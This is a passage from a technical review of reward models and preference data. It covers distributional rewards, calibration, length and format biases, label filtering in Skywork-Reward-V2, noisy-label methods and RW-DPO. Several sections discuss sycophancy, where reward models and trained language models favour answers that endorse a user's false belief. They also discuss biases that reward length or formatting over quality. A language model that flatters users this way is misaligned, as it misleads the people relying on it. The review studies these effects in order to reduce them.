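The best distributional model on each dataset improved AUROC by about 0.16 over Bradley-Terry with majority labels, and predicting a mean and spread did not reduce accuracy. But the models detect diverging pairs only weakly. If divisiveness scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.648 means a threshold that catches half of the diverging pairs would also flag 30% of the agreed ones.

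*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematical obstacle to learning the spread of scores from preference pairs alone. In a model with normally distributed scores, the probability of preferring A to B depends on the difference between their means divided by their combined spread. Doubling all means and standard deviations leaves every preference probability unchanged, so the overall scale of the spread is arbitrary.

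Fang and colleagues add two labels for each response, one for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and one for whether it exceeds a high threshold. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If a response exceeds the low one 84% of the time and the high one 16% of the time, its quality must have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

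In their experiments, the threshold labels came from another reward model or from an AI judge. With labels from the judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref reached 80.4% accuracy on RewardBench, against 71.7% for Bradley-Terry trained on vote shares. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, it scored slightly lower than Bradley-Terry, at 58.2% against 59.3%. The extra labels may add the judge's opinions as well as information about the spread. The spread learned from a single judge's verdicts may also not match the spread of opinion among people.

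Wang, He and colleagues drop the assumption of a normal distribution. Their reward model turns random noise into a score in several steps, guided by the prompt and response, and repeating this 32 times produces a set of scores that can form separate clusters. On HelpSteer2, they compared these clusters with how far apart people's helpfulness ratings were:

| Human ratings of the response | Predicted scores form separate clusters |
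|---|---|
| Within one point of each other | 37.6% |
| At least two points apart | 55.5% |
| Both low and high ratings | 63.2% |

The trend is clear, but there are many false alarms. About 47% of the responses with clustered predictions are ones on which raters stayed within one point, because such responses make up more than half of the total. Used as a yes-or-no test for separating polarised ratings from close ones, the clusters would have an AUROC of about 0.63. That is close to the earlier models' results, although this task concerns single responses rather than pairs.

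The model did score higher on average than comparable reward models (66.2 across several benchmarks, against 62.3 and 64.1). This is good evidence that a reward model can produce richer output without becoming less accurate, but weaker evidence that reward models have become better at detecting disagreement.

Someone who knows the spread still has to decide how to use it. When Wang, He and colleagues subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from each response's average score, they selected responses that did better on two benchmarks, by at most 0.4 points. Such a penalty favours answers that few people object to. This may be a fair compromise on a divisive question, but it also counts against an answer that a minority values highly.

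### Calibration and the model's own ignorance

A well-calibrated reward model can still be confident about contested pairs. In *WildReward* (2026), confidence derived from a reward model's margins was on average within 3 percentage points of its actual accuracy, after rescaling on half of the test data, but the benchmark treats one response in each pair as correct. If every pair in a dataset had a 70–30 vote and the label recorded only the majority's choice, a model that always identified the majority would be perfectly calibrated at 100% confidence, even though every pair was contested.

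The choice of training labels affects calibration. Fang and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better and a constant prediction of 50% scores 0.25. On PPE-P, their Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref vote shares scored 0.236, while the version trained on majority labels scored 0.295, worse than always predicting 50%. On RewardBench, where pairs have clear right answers, the majority version's more decisive predictions scored better, at 0.194 against 0.209.

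Even a reward model that is calibrated to individual votes may not distinguish contested pairs from settled ones. Suppose that 40% of pairs are unanimous and 60% are evenly split, and the model always gives the response it favors a 70% chance of winning a vote. If it favors the right response in every unanimous pair, it will match 70% of all votes and be perfectly calibrated, yet its margin will be the same size for both kinds of pair. To tell them apart, the model has to predict each pair's own vote share. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains AI judges to predict the full distribution of human judgments instead of a single correct answer.

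A model's prediction may also be uncertain because its training data included too few similar examples. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, calls this epistemic uncertainty and calls ambiguity in the human data aleatoric uncertainty. More labels reduce epistemic uncertainty, but they only make the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty more precise. *RewardUQ* (2026) expresses epistemic uncertainty as upper and lower bounds around the model's predicted score. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) reports detecting both inconsistent labels and unfamiliar inputs better than earlier models, though a pair with inconsistent labels isn't necessarily contested.

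It is uncertain how well any model can predict disagreement from the text alone. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) found a moderate correlation between predicted and actual variation in ratings. Items that split people into opposing camps were harder to predict, and models often underestimated how divided people were. In *Learning Who Disagrees* (2026), Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues also report that prompted language models failed to reproduce the structure of human disagreement, even when they reasoned step by step. For now, developers who need to know whether a pair is contested have to ask several people.

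## Are shared biases strongest in the confident pairs?

A large margin may come from a real difference in quality, from a feature the reward model wrongly rewards, such as length, or from both. The most confident pairs can therefore have both accurate labels and a strong bias.

### Length in the most confident pairs

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found this pattern in three datasets. WebGPT contains human choices between long answers to general questions. Stack takes its preferences from upvotes on technical questions. RLCD contains synthetic dialogues in which a model wrote the worse responses after being told to be unhelpful.

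The researchers trained a reward model on each dataset for five passes. For every training pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and averaged the difference over the last four passes. They then sorted the pairs into bins by this difference and counted how often the chosen response was the longer one. Across all pairs, the share was 56%, 60% and 63% in the three datasets. It rose steadily with the score difference, so longer responses were chosen most often where the model was confidently right. Where the model was confidently wrong, the chosen response was mostly the shorter one, and the model had scored the longer one higher.

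Most pairs had differences near zero. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the reward models learned little from these pairs and relied too much on a small set of easy pairs in which length predicted the preferred answer. They tested this by training new reward models on about half the data, which they describe as the low-confidence examples. Their written rule is ambiguous, since it requires confidence to be below a lower threshold and above a higher one. The table compares this change with two other changes to the data. The first number in each cell is the correlation between length and score among eight answers to the same prompt, and the second is accuracy on test pairs.

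| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.72, 61.5% | 0.55, 70.0% | 0.67, 80.0% |
| Low-confidence pairs | 0.67, 58.8% | 0.31, 59.5% | 0.57, 77.2% |
| Pairs balanced by length | −0.13, 52.6% | −0.09, 61.9% | 0.62, 73.1% |
| All pairs plus mismatched answers | 0.35, 62.5% | 0.37, 72.6% | 0.43, 80.0% |

Low-confidence training weakened the link to length on all three datasets, but it also lowered accuracy. Some of that loss may come from having half as much data, which the researchers could have checked by training on a random half. The resulting reward models did not produce better language models. Simulated judges preferred the language models from standard training in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT and Stack, and were evenly divided on RLCD.

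The last row shows a more encouraging result. Singhal and colleagues added pairs in which a response to the prompt beats a response to a different prompt. These pairs are very easy, and the reward model soon became confident about them, yet they reduced the length correlation more than low-confidence training did on two of the three datasets, without lowering accuracy. Easy pairs therefore don't have to teach a preference for length. These are easy because one response is off topic, so they teach relevance.

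Length can also be a legitimate signal of quality, because a longer answer may contain more information. But the learned reward models seem to have added little beyond length. When Singhal and colleagues rewarded a language model for length alone on WebGPT, simulated judges preferred its answers over those of the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a model trained against the learned reward.

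### What later studies found about length and format

Length bias also distorts the accuracy figures that developers use to check a reward model. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, report that the chosen response is the longer one in 58% of the test pairs they took from Anthropic's data. A rule that always picked the longer response would therefore be 58% accurate on those pairs. They also found that scores rose steeply with length among short responses, levelled off among longer ones and in some cases fell slightly for the longest.

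Format can have an even stronger effect than length. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured how little data it takes to create such a bias. They started from UltraFeedback and kept only pairs whose AI scores differed by more than 1.0, which is a filter by external margin. They removed all pairs that contained bold text or lists, then added a few pairs in which the two responses were identical except that the chosen one had the format. Finally, they tested how often each reward model preferred a formatted response to the same response without the format:

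| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers bold text | Prefers a list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The smallest addition was at most about 100 pairs. It probably had such a large effect because only format could explain those labels, and nothing in the remaining data contradicted that explanation. Selecting pairs with clear score differences did not protect against this effect.

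The same filter may have strengthened the bias. When Zhang, Xiong and colleagues left formatted responses in the filtered data and added nothing, the reward model preferred bold text 89% of the time and lists 92.5%. In a widely used version of UltraFeedback, chosen responses contain these formats only slightly more often than rejected ones (3.2% against 2.6% for bold text, and 34.5% against 27.9% for lists). A DPO model trained on that version had no preference for lists and mostly preferred text without bold. But it also had a different base model and training method, so the comparison is only weak evidence. Training a reward model on the same data without the filter would show whether the filter strengthened the bias.

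Deleting every pair that contains a suspect format removed 57% of the pairs and lowered accuracy on hard chat comparisons from 71.4% to 64.4%.

Since then, length bias has changed direction in some models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. They paired a wrong answer with a correct one that was either similar in length (about 170 words) or padded to an average of 477 words. An older model did no better than chance when the lengths were similar but often picked the correct answer when it was padded, consistent with a preference for length. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, chose the correct answer less often when it was padded. Most of the AI judges tested in *Judging the Judges* (2026) favour longer responses, but Claude Sonnet 4 favours concise ones.

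A developer who selects pairs by margin therefore can't assume that the bias favors longer answers and correct for it in advance. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), reward models rely on several correlated features that are each partly informative about quality, so correcting for one can shift training pressure to the others. One of these features is a confident tone. Fein and colleagues found that reward model accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began by admitting uncertainty. In a preference dataset, a pair whose better answer is hedged would then have a small or negative margin, and a margin filter would tend to remove it.

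### How accuracy and bias rise together

A simple invented model shows why selecting by margin can improve the labels and still concentrate a bias. Suppose that the reward model's margin is

margin = quality difference + 0.5 × length difference

and that the two differences are independent and follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Of the margin's variance of 1.25, quality contributes 1 and length 0.25. A margin of a given size therefore consists, on average, of four parts quality and one part length bonus.

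| Margin | Higher-scoring response is better | Average quality difference | Average length difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 99.6% | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 2.5 | Nearly 100% | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Pairs at a margin of 2.5 contain almost no errors, but their winning responses are longer by one standard deviation, five times the gap at a margin of 0.5. The model also reproduces the confident mistakes that Singhal and colleagues found. If the better response gets the lower score, it must be the shorter one, because only length can outweigh quality in the formula.

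The effect of training on these pairs depends on where the labels came from. The next table shows how often the winner is the longer response. The middle column uses labels from people who always picked the better response, whatever its length. The last column counts the reward model's preferred response as the winner, as in CW-PO.

| Pairs in training | Human labels | Reward model's labels |
|---|---|---|
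| All pairs | 50% | 65% |
| Half with the largest margins | 71% | 73% |
| Fifth with the largest margins | 80% | 80% |

When the reward model labels the pairs, selecting the confident ones makes longer winners more common, but it also widens the quality gap in the same proportion. Every label follows the rule that one unit of length is worth half a unit of quality, whichever pairs remain. A new model that learns this rule inherits the bias, but selection does not make the bias worse.

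With human labels, selecting confident pairs introduces a length bias. Length doesn't predict the winner in the full dataset, but the filter keeps good long responses and drops many good short ones, whose margins are smaller. A new model that could measure quality perfectly would still learn to ignore length, because length doesn't affect the label once quality is known. But real models measure quality imperfectly. When two responses look equally good to such a model, the longer one is now more likely to have won, so using length improves the model's predictions.

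Selection can also amplify a bias that is already in the reward model's labels. This happens when extreme length differences are more common than extreme quality differences. Suppose that nine pairs in ten have modest length differences (a variance of 0.5) and the tenth has large ones (a variance of 5.5), which leaves the overall variance at 1. The table shows the average length difference for each unit of quality difference:

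| Margin | Normal length differences | Occasional extreme ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.76 |

In the last column, the favoured response is still the better one 99% of the time at a margin of 4, so an accuracy check would miss the change. The effect reverses if quality has the more extreme differences, for example because some responses are off topic or broken, and the most confident pairs then contain less length bias for each unit of quality. This may partly explain why mismatched answers helped Singhal and colleagues' reward models. The levelling off that Zhao and colleagues found also limits the damage, since a very long response gains little over a long one.

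### When annotators share the bias

Agreement has the same weakness as a margin if annotators share a bias. Suppose that half the pairs concern a misconception that 80% of annotators hold, and the other half concern a subject that 60% of them judge correctly. A single vote is wrong 60% of the time, but a unanimous verdict from a panel of four is wrong 77% of the time, because panels are unanimous on 41% of the misconception pairs and only 16% of the others.

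Sycophancy is a likely case. Shapira and colleagues trace it to "mixed" pairs, in which one response endorses the user's false belief and the other corrects it. They average, over these pairs, the log-odds that annotators prefer the endorsing response. If the votes follow the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model gives endorsing responses a higher average score exactly when this average is positive. In that case, lightly training the language model to increase its reward makes it more sycophantic.

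Log-odds give lopsided votes much more influence than narrow ones. Suppose 55% of annotators prefer each of nine mildly endorsing responses to the same correction, but only 5% prefer a tenth that endorses something absurd. The log-odds are 0.20 for each of the nine and −2.94 for the tenth, so the average is −0.11. The reward model therefore scores the correction higher than the endorsing responses on average, even though most annotators prefer the endorsing response in nine of the ten comparisons.

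Weighting by agreement can therefore reduce sycophancy as well as increase it. Suppose the reward model learns a single bonus for endorsing the user. With equal weights, the ten votes average 50%, so there is no bonus. Weighting each pair by the winner's lead lowers the average to 30%, because annotators agree most about the absurd case. If nine votes were instead at 45% and one at 95%, the same weighting would raise the average from 50% to 70%. Whether confidence weighting helps depends on whether annotators agree most when they reject flattery or when they reward it.

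Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user states a false belief and, for each one, sampled 64 responses endorsing the belief and 64 correcting it. Public reward models gave the endorsing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring response from a larger number of candidates increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest. The experiment did not compare human agreement between the two groups of questions, so it can't show whether the pairs people agree on most are also the most sycophantic.

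How developers collect labels may matter here. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy grows when the person who writes a prompt also judges the responses, because that person is likely to share the prompt's misconceptions. Having different people write the prompts and judge the responses would weaken this link, but it would not help with a misconception that most people hold.

Working conditions can also create a shared bias. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, strain raises the share of votes for emotionally validating responses from 50% to 53%. Quality checks based on agreement may miss such a shift because annotators who share the same conditions tend to agree with one another.

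Selecting by agreement would enlarge the bias. If three annotators judge each pair, keeping only unanimous verdicts cubes the odds of 53 to 47, so validating responses win 59% of the remaining pairs. The score difference rises from 0.12 to 0.36. Under the same assumptions as before (β = 0.1 and an even start), the trained model would write the validating response 97% of the time instead of 77%.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of a group, provide only as much independent information as 48 people. This correlation doesn't change the average shift, but it makes the shift harder to estimate and so harder to notice. Nobody has measured the correlation among preference annotators. If the hypothesis is right, strained annotators should favour validation mainly on prompts about distress or loneliness, and this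 tendency should be stronger the longer they have worked with disturbing material. Testing whether it strengthens over time requires records that only the companies and their contractors hold.

### The case of Skywork-Reward-V2

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence against the worry about bias. It introduces the family of reward models that includes CW-PO's main judge. The team gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources, used models to choose which labels to trust, and then had people check those choices.

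Annotators first verified a set of pairs under detailed guidelines. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and could consult language models, but had to make the final decision themselves. Language models then labelled similar pairs, using the human-verified ones as examples. In each of eight rounds, the developers trained a reward model, found the kinds of pairs it got wrong and collected more labels for those. This produced about a million pairs.

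For the remaining tens of millions, the developers used two reward models. One was the best model from the eight rounds, and the other had trained only on human-verified pairs. A model counted as agreeing with a label if it gave the recorded choice a probability above 50%. In their test of this filter, Liu and colleagues kept pairs whose labels both models supported, flipped the labels that the models contradicted, and showed samples of both kinds to people. They repeated the test with two older Skywork models:

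| Models used as the filter | People agree with kept labels | People agree with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, 8 billion parameters | 69% | 57% |
| Older model, 27 billion parameters | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| Best model from the eight rounds | 78% | 79% |
| Model trained on human-verified pairs | 84% | 88% |
| Both new models | 86% | 92% |

People accepted 92% of the labels that the new filter flipped, so the filter wasn't mainly enforcing quirks that people don't share. When a good reward model contradicts a label in public preference data, the label is usually wrong by human standards. But the smaller, older model's flips did little better than chance. Combining the older models didn't help, which suggests that they make many of the same mistakes. Shared mistakes would also undermine BeeS.

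Liu and colleagues conclude that the filter reduces systematic biases instead of amplifying them. Their test supports this for biases that the reward models have and people lack, but human agreement can't reveal a bias that the judges share with the annotators. If both groups prefer flattery, for example, the judges would approve of the flattering answers that the annotators chose. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their data may reflect demographic or cultural biases in the annotator pool.

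The agreement rate also doesn't show which responses the remaining errors favour. Suppose people would choose the longer response in half of the kept pairs. The longer response would win 64% of the pairs if the 14% of labels they reject all favoured it, and 50% if the errors were balanced. Comparing the length of the winners in the two groups of rejected labels would distinguish these cases.

Selecting pairs can introduce a bias even if people agree with every label that remains. In the invented example, the reward model agrees with 85% of the human labels. If a developer deletes the other 15%, every remaining label is correct, but the longer response now wins 59% of the pairs instead of 50% because of which pairs were deleted. Flipping those labels instead of deleting them would raise the share to 65%, but people would reject all of the flips, so this part of Liu and colleagues' test would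 expose the problem.

The selection also differs from most confidence weighting because it did not favour large margins, and a probability of 51% was enough to keep a pair. Liu and colleagues don't report agreement separately for the most confident pairs or say how many pairs people judged. The released models trained on 26 million selected pairs, and only one experimental model also trained on flipped pairs.

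RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can recognise the better answer when style favours it, when style is neutral and when style favours the worse answer. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 97.0%, 95.0% and 86.5%, while its predecessor of the same size scored 70.5%, 74.2% and 49.3%. A pipeline that filters by model agreement can therefore produce a reward model that is much less sensitive to style. Model size also matters. The smallest version, with 0.6 billion parameters, was trained on the same selected pairs, but its score fell from 90.3% when style favoured the better answer to 54.8% when style favoured the worse one.

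Fein and colleagues tested three of the Skywork models for biases that style benchmarks miss. They took questions that each reward model had answered correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The Skywork models favoured the user's suggestion in 24%, 31% and 43% of cases, compared with 58% and 63% for two reward models from other developers. At least one of the Skywork models also penalised long correct answers. Sycophancy therefore remained after the selection, but without a version trained on unselected pairs, we can't tell whether the filter made it stronger or weaker.

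Liu and colleagues also repeated the eight rounds without human guidance, using only a reward model and language models. Selection then raised the average benchmark score from 72.2 to 74.2, and adding flipped pairs raised it to 74.5. With human guidance, selection raised the score to 79.0, and adding flipped pairs raised it to 83.0. Most of the benefit came from checking the models against new human judgments, which a developer who only sorts existing pairs by margin does not have.

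## What happens when a model decides which labels to trust?

The filter behind Skywork-Reward-V2 flipped labels that two reward models contradicted, and people agreed with most of the flips. The idea comes from research on label noise, where a model still learning from imperfect labels is also used to help identify which of them are wrong. This works well when the unusual labels are mistakes, but preference data also contains unusual labels that annotators chose deliberately.

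### Small losses as a sign of clean labels

Neural networks learn regular patterns before exceptions. If some dogs in a set of photographs are labelled "cat", a network first learns what most cats look like and only later memorises the mislabelled dogs. Early in training, correct labels therefore tend to have small losses and wrong ones large losses. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) uses this difference to select training examples, keeping those with the smallest losses in each small batch and dropping the rest. It keeps nearly everything at first, then gradually drops more until the dropped share equals the estimated rate of wrong labels.

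A network that selects its own training data can reinforce its mistakes. If it keeps a wrongly labelled example, it learns from that example, whose loss then shrinks, which makes the network likelier to keep it again. Han and colleagues therefore train two networks from different starting points, and each selects the examples for the other. They tested this on handwritten digits after deliberately corrupting the labels:

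| Corrupted labels | No selection | One network selects for itself | Two networks select for each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45%, each digit confused with one other digit | 56.5% | 80.9% | 87.6% |
| 50%, spread over all other digits | 66.1% | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| 20%, spread over all other digits | 94.1% | 96.7% | 97.3% |

Selecting which labels to trust clearly helps, and the second network matters most when the label errors follow a pattern. But the exchange between the networks only corrects mistakes they don't share, so both will learn a bias that runs through all the labels.

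*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) uses a similar idea to clean a dataset before the final training. A model first predicts the label of each example without having trained on that example. Each class's threshold is the average probability that the model gives to that class among the examples labelled with it. The method flags an example when the probability of a different class reaches that class's threshold. In preference data, the two classes would be "first response better" and "second response better". If the model gave the recorded choice a probability of 72% on average in both classes, the method would flag every pair where the model gave the rejected response 72% or more.

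### Why a sincere minority looks like noise

Northcutt and colleagues assume that every example has one true label and that the chance of an error depends only on that label. Small-loss selection also needs correct labels to outnumber wrong ones. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (2021) explains theoretically why selection works under this condition and reports that it may fail otherwise. Handwritten digits fit these assumptions well, but contested pairs don't, because they have no single true label and the amount of disagreement depends on the subject.

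In the earlier example, 80% of annotators prefer cautious answers and 20% prefer blunt ones, with one vote per pair. A model that has learned these shares has a loss of 0.22 on a vote for caution and 1.61 on a vote for bluntness. If a developer believes that 20% of the labels are wrong and drops the 20% with the largest losses, this removes every vote for bluntness and none for caution. The losses would be the same if everyone preferred caution and 20% of the votes were mistakes, so the filter makes both populations look unanimous.

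Xia, Liu and colleagues (2021) recognise part of this problem in *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels*. A large loss may mean the label is wrong, or that the example belongs to an underrepresented group the network has rarely selected. Their method gives rarely selected examples a bonus so that the network trains on some of them, then checks whether their losses fall.

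This could help preserve preference pairs on unusual subjects, since a model can recognise the subject from the text. It would help less when annotators disagree with the majority about the same prompts, because the text doesn't show which group an annotator belongs to. The model can then fit votes for blunt answers better only by fitting votes for cautious answers worse.

The same confusion undermines attempts to help minorities. Some methods retrain a model on the examples it got wrong, on the assumption that these come mostly from groups it serves badly. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) found that as label noise increased, mislabelled majority examples crowded out minority examples in the retraining set, even with a noise-resistant loss.

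Asking annotators to reconsider their labels finds errors better than looking at losses does. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators decided for 500 pairs of sentences whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. They could choose several labels and gave a reason for each. At least a month later, they judged all the reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if the annotators who had chosen it no longer accepted any of the reasons they had given for it.

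By this standard, 129 of the 878 labels were errors. Without them, each sentence pair still had an average of 1.5 different labels, so much of the disagreement remained after reflection. Automatic error detectors, including ones that track how a model learns each example, were much worse at finding the errors than people or GPT-4. The sentence pairs came from a collection chosen for annotator disagreement, which makes errors hard to detect, but contested preference pairs present the same difficulty.

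*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the label errors that confident learning flagged in a set of small photographs did not match the ones people recognised. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023) cautions that a model's low confidence may reflect its difficulty with nuanced tasks rather than an annotator's mistake.

### Weighting each label by the model's own probability

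A gentler approach keeps every label but gives less weight to those the model finds unlikely. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, replace the usual loss, −log s, where s is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label, with

loss = (1 − s^k) / k

The exponent k, which the paper calls q, lies between 0 and 1. As k approaches 0, the loss approaches the usual one. Its gradient is the usual gradient multiplied by a weight, s^k, where s is the model's own probability for the label. With k = 0.5, a label that the model considers 64% likely has a weight of 0.8, and the opposite label has a weight of 0.6.

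Zhang and Sabuncu wanted a compromise between fast learning and resistance to wrong labels. The usual loss concentrates on examples where the model's prediction doesn't match the label, which speeds up learning but also makes the model memorise labelling errors. With k = 1, the loss resists these errors, but the model learns very slowly. On a dataset with 100 image categories, a model trained with k = 1 reached 38% accuracy after 2,000 passes through the data, while one trained with the usual loss reached 40% after seven.

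Unlike a weight that depends only on the pair, this one changes the best margin even for a pair on its own, because it favours one side of the vote. Suppose that a share p of annotators prefers A to B and that the model gives A a probability of s = σ(d). Votes for A push the margin d up with a force of p s^k (1 − s), and votes for B push it down with a force of (1 − p)(1 − s)^k s. Training settles where the two are equal:

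p s^k (1 − s) = (1 − p)(1 − s)^k s

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) s^k (1 − s) gives

p/(1 − p) = (s/(1 − s))^(1 − k)

The logarithm of s/(1 − s) is d, so

d = logit(p) / (1 − k)

The weight therefore stretches the log-odds of every vote by a factor of 1/(1 − k):

| Vote | k = 0 | k = 0.25 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.7 | k = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55–45 | 55% | 56.6% | 59.9% | 66.1% | 88.1% |
| 70–30 | 70% | 75.6% | 84.5% | 94.4% | 99.98% |
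| 90–10 | 90% | 94.9% | 98.8% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |

At k = 0.5, the model fits a 70–30 vote as 84.5 to 15.5. As k approaches 1, the minority's fitted share approaches zero. At k = 1, the two forces are p s(1 − s) and (1 − p) s(1 − s), so the majority's force is larger at every margin and d grows without limit, even for a 51–49 vote.

This stretching makes the method useful against random errors. If everyone prefers A but a fifth of the votes are mistakes, the recorded vote is 80–20, and k = 0.7 turns it into 99%, which is close to the truth. But if a fifth of the annotators really prefer B, the same 99% is badly wrong. Zhang and Sabuncu make the same assumption about errors as Northcutt and colleagues.

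They also tested a stricter version, which ignores any label to which the model assigns a probability below 0.5. They designed it for classifying images into ten or a hundred categories. A preference pair has only two options, so this rule would discard every vote for the response the model considers less likely.

### How RW-DPO treats a contradicted label

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, apply selective correction to DPO. Their method, RW-DPO, gives each pair a weight w between 0 and 1, which stands for the chance that the label reports the true preference and not its opposite. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability of s, the chance of seeing that label is

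w s + (1 − w)(1 − s)

With w = 1, this is plain DPO. With w = 0.5, the result is 50% whatever the model predicts, so the model learns nothing from the pair. With w = 0, the model trains on the reversed label.

Training starts as plain DPO with all weights at 1. RW-DPO then divides each pair's implicit margin by a measure of how widely margins vary across the data. A pair keeps its full weight if the model favours the recorded choice or only mildly favours the other response. Past a cut-off, which Luo and colleagues set at 0.85 for their language model, the weight falls as the model favours the other response more strongly. Training continues with the new weights, which the method recomputes along the way. A penalty discourages low weights, but it weakens as a weight falls, so the weight of a contradicted pair can keep falling. Once it is below a chosen level, the method sets it to 0 and reverses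 the label.

In the language model experiments, Luo and colleagues set this level so low that no label could reverse. The most strongly contradicted pairs fell to a minimum weight of 0.54, where 0.5 means no influence. By their gradient formula, a contradicted pair with weight w keeps at most 2w − 1 of the influence it would have in plain DPO, which is about 8% at w = 0.54.

The researchers trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs after flipping up to 30% of the labels at random. A Skywork-Reward-V2 model compared the Qwen model's responses to 2,000 prompts with those of a plain DPO model trained on the unflipped labels, so 50% means the two sets of responses were equally good. The table shows averages over three runs. "Corrected DPO" adjusts the loss for the true flip rate, which the researchers supplied. PLC-DPO, another recent method, trains on a mixture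 of each label and its reverse.

| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Corrected DPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Plain DPO got steadily worse as the share of flipped labels grew, and RW-DPO did not. But RW-DPO was not very good at finding the flipped labels:

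| | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels that lost weight | 31% | 31% | 30% |
| Unflipped labels that lost weight | 11% | 11% | 13% |
| Flipped labels among all that lost weight | 24% | 40% | 50% |

About seven in ten flipped labels kept their full weight, and at least half of the labels that lost weight were unflipped. PLC-DPO did just as well overall, although it corrected flipped and unflipped pairs about equally. Both methods also beat plain DPO when no labels were flipped. Finding the flipped labels therefore can't explain the whole gain.

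One possibility is that UltraFeedback's original labels, which come from language models, contain many errors. Another is that the methods simply make the model more decisive. Luo and colleagues note that reducing the weight of contradicted pairs enlarges the margins, as the calculation for Zhang and Sabuncu's loss predicts.

Accuracy on held-out, unflipped pairs fits the second explanation better. With no labels flipped, RW-DPO's model ranked 65.1% of these pairs as labelled, against 66.7% for plain DPO. With 30% of labels flipped, the figures were 61.2% and 65.3%. RW-DPO's model wrote responses that the judge preferred, but it predicted individual preferences less well. We would expect this from a model that had learned typical preferences more strongly and lost some unusual ones, but Luo and colleagues did not examine which preferences it lost.

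### What one label can reveal

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on every method of this kind. Suppose that someone knows a pair's true margin d, and that its label is equally likely to be flipped or unflipped. The best possible guess from one annotation is still wrong with probability

1 / (1 + e^|d|)

This is 30% for a margin of 0.85 and 4.7% for a margin of 3. It equals the chance that an honest annotator picks the less popular response, because a flipped majority vote looks the same as an honest minority vote.

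A method can identify every flipped label in a dataset of n pairs only if all margins are slightly larger than log n. For 19,852 pairs that is about 9.9, which corresponds to 99.995% of people preferring the same response. If a fixed share of the pairs have margins below a fixed bound, the chance of identifying every flip approaches zero as the dataset grows, whatever the method. Adding pairs doesn't help, because each new label may also be flipped, but collecting more annotations of the same pair would help with random flips.

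Usually fewer than half of labels are flipped, which makes overruling them riskier. If a fifth of labels are flipped and the true margin is 0.85, only 37% of the labels favoring the less popular response are flips, and the other 63% are genuine preferences. At a margin of 3, 83% are flips. It therefore seems sensible to correct only labels that strongly conflict with the model's predictions, as RW-DPO does.

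These figures use the true margin, but a model has only its own estimate. The reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested on MultiPref gave about as large a margin to pairs annotators disagreed on as to pairs they agreed on. If a model gives a pair a margin of 3 when people are split 60–40, only 27% of the labels it contradicts are flips, and the other 73% record what an annotator sincerely preferred.

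### What RW-DPO would do to a dissenting group

RW-DPO assumes one true preference behind each label, so it has no separate category for a person who disagrees. Its effect on a dissenting group depends on whether the first stage of plain DPO has learned the group's preferences.

Suppose the group votes on the same kinds of pairs as everyone else and is outvoted, like the 20% who prefer blunt answers. If their votes lie two units of spread on the wrong side of zero, the formula with the language model settings gives them a weight of about 0.64, which leaves them at most 28% of their ordinary influence. Ignoring DPO's own weights, their share of the total influence falls from 20% to at most 6.5%. The model then leans further towards caution and disagrees more strongly with their votes. At the minimum weight of 0.54, their share is about 2%. With settings that allow reversal, their votes could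 count in favour of caution.

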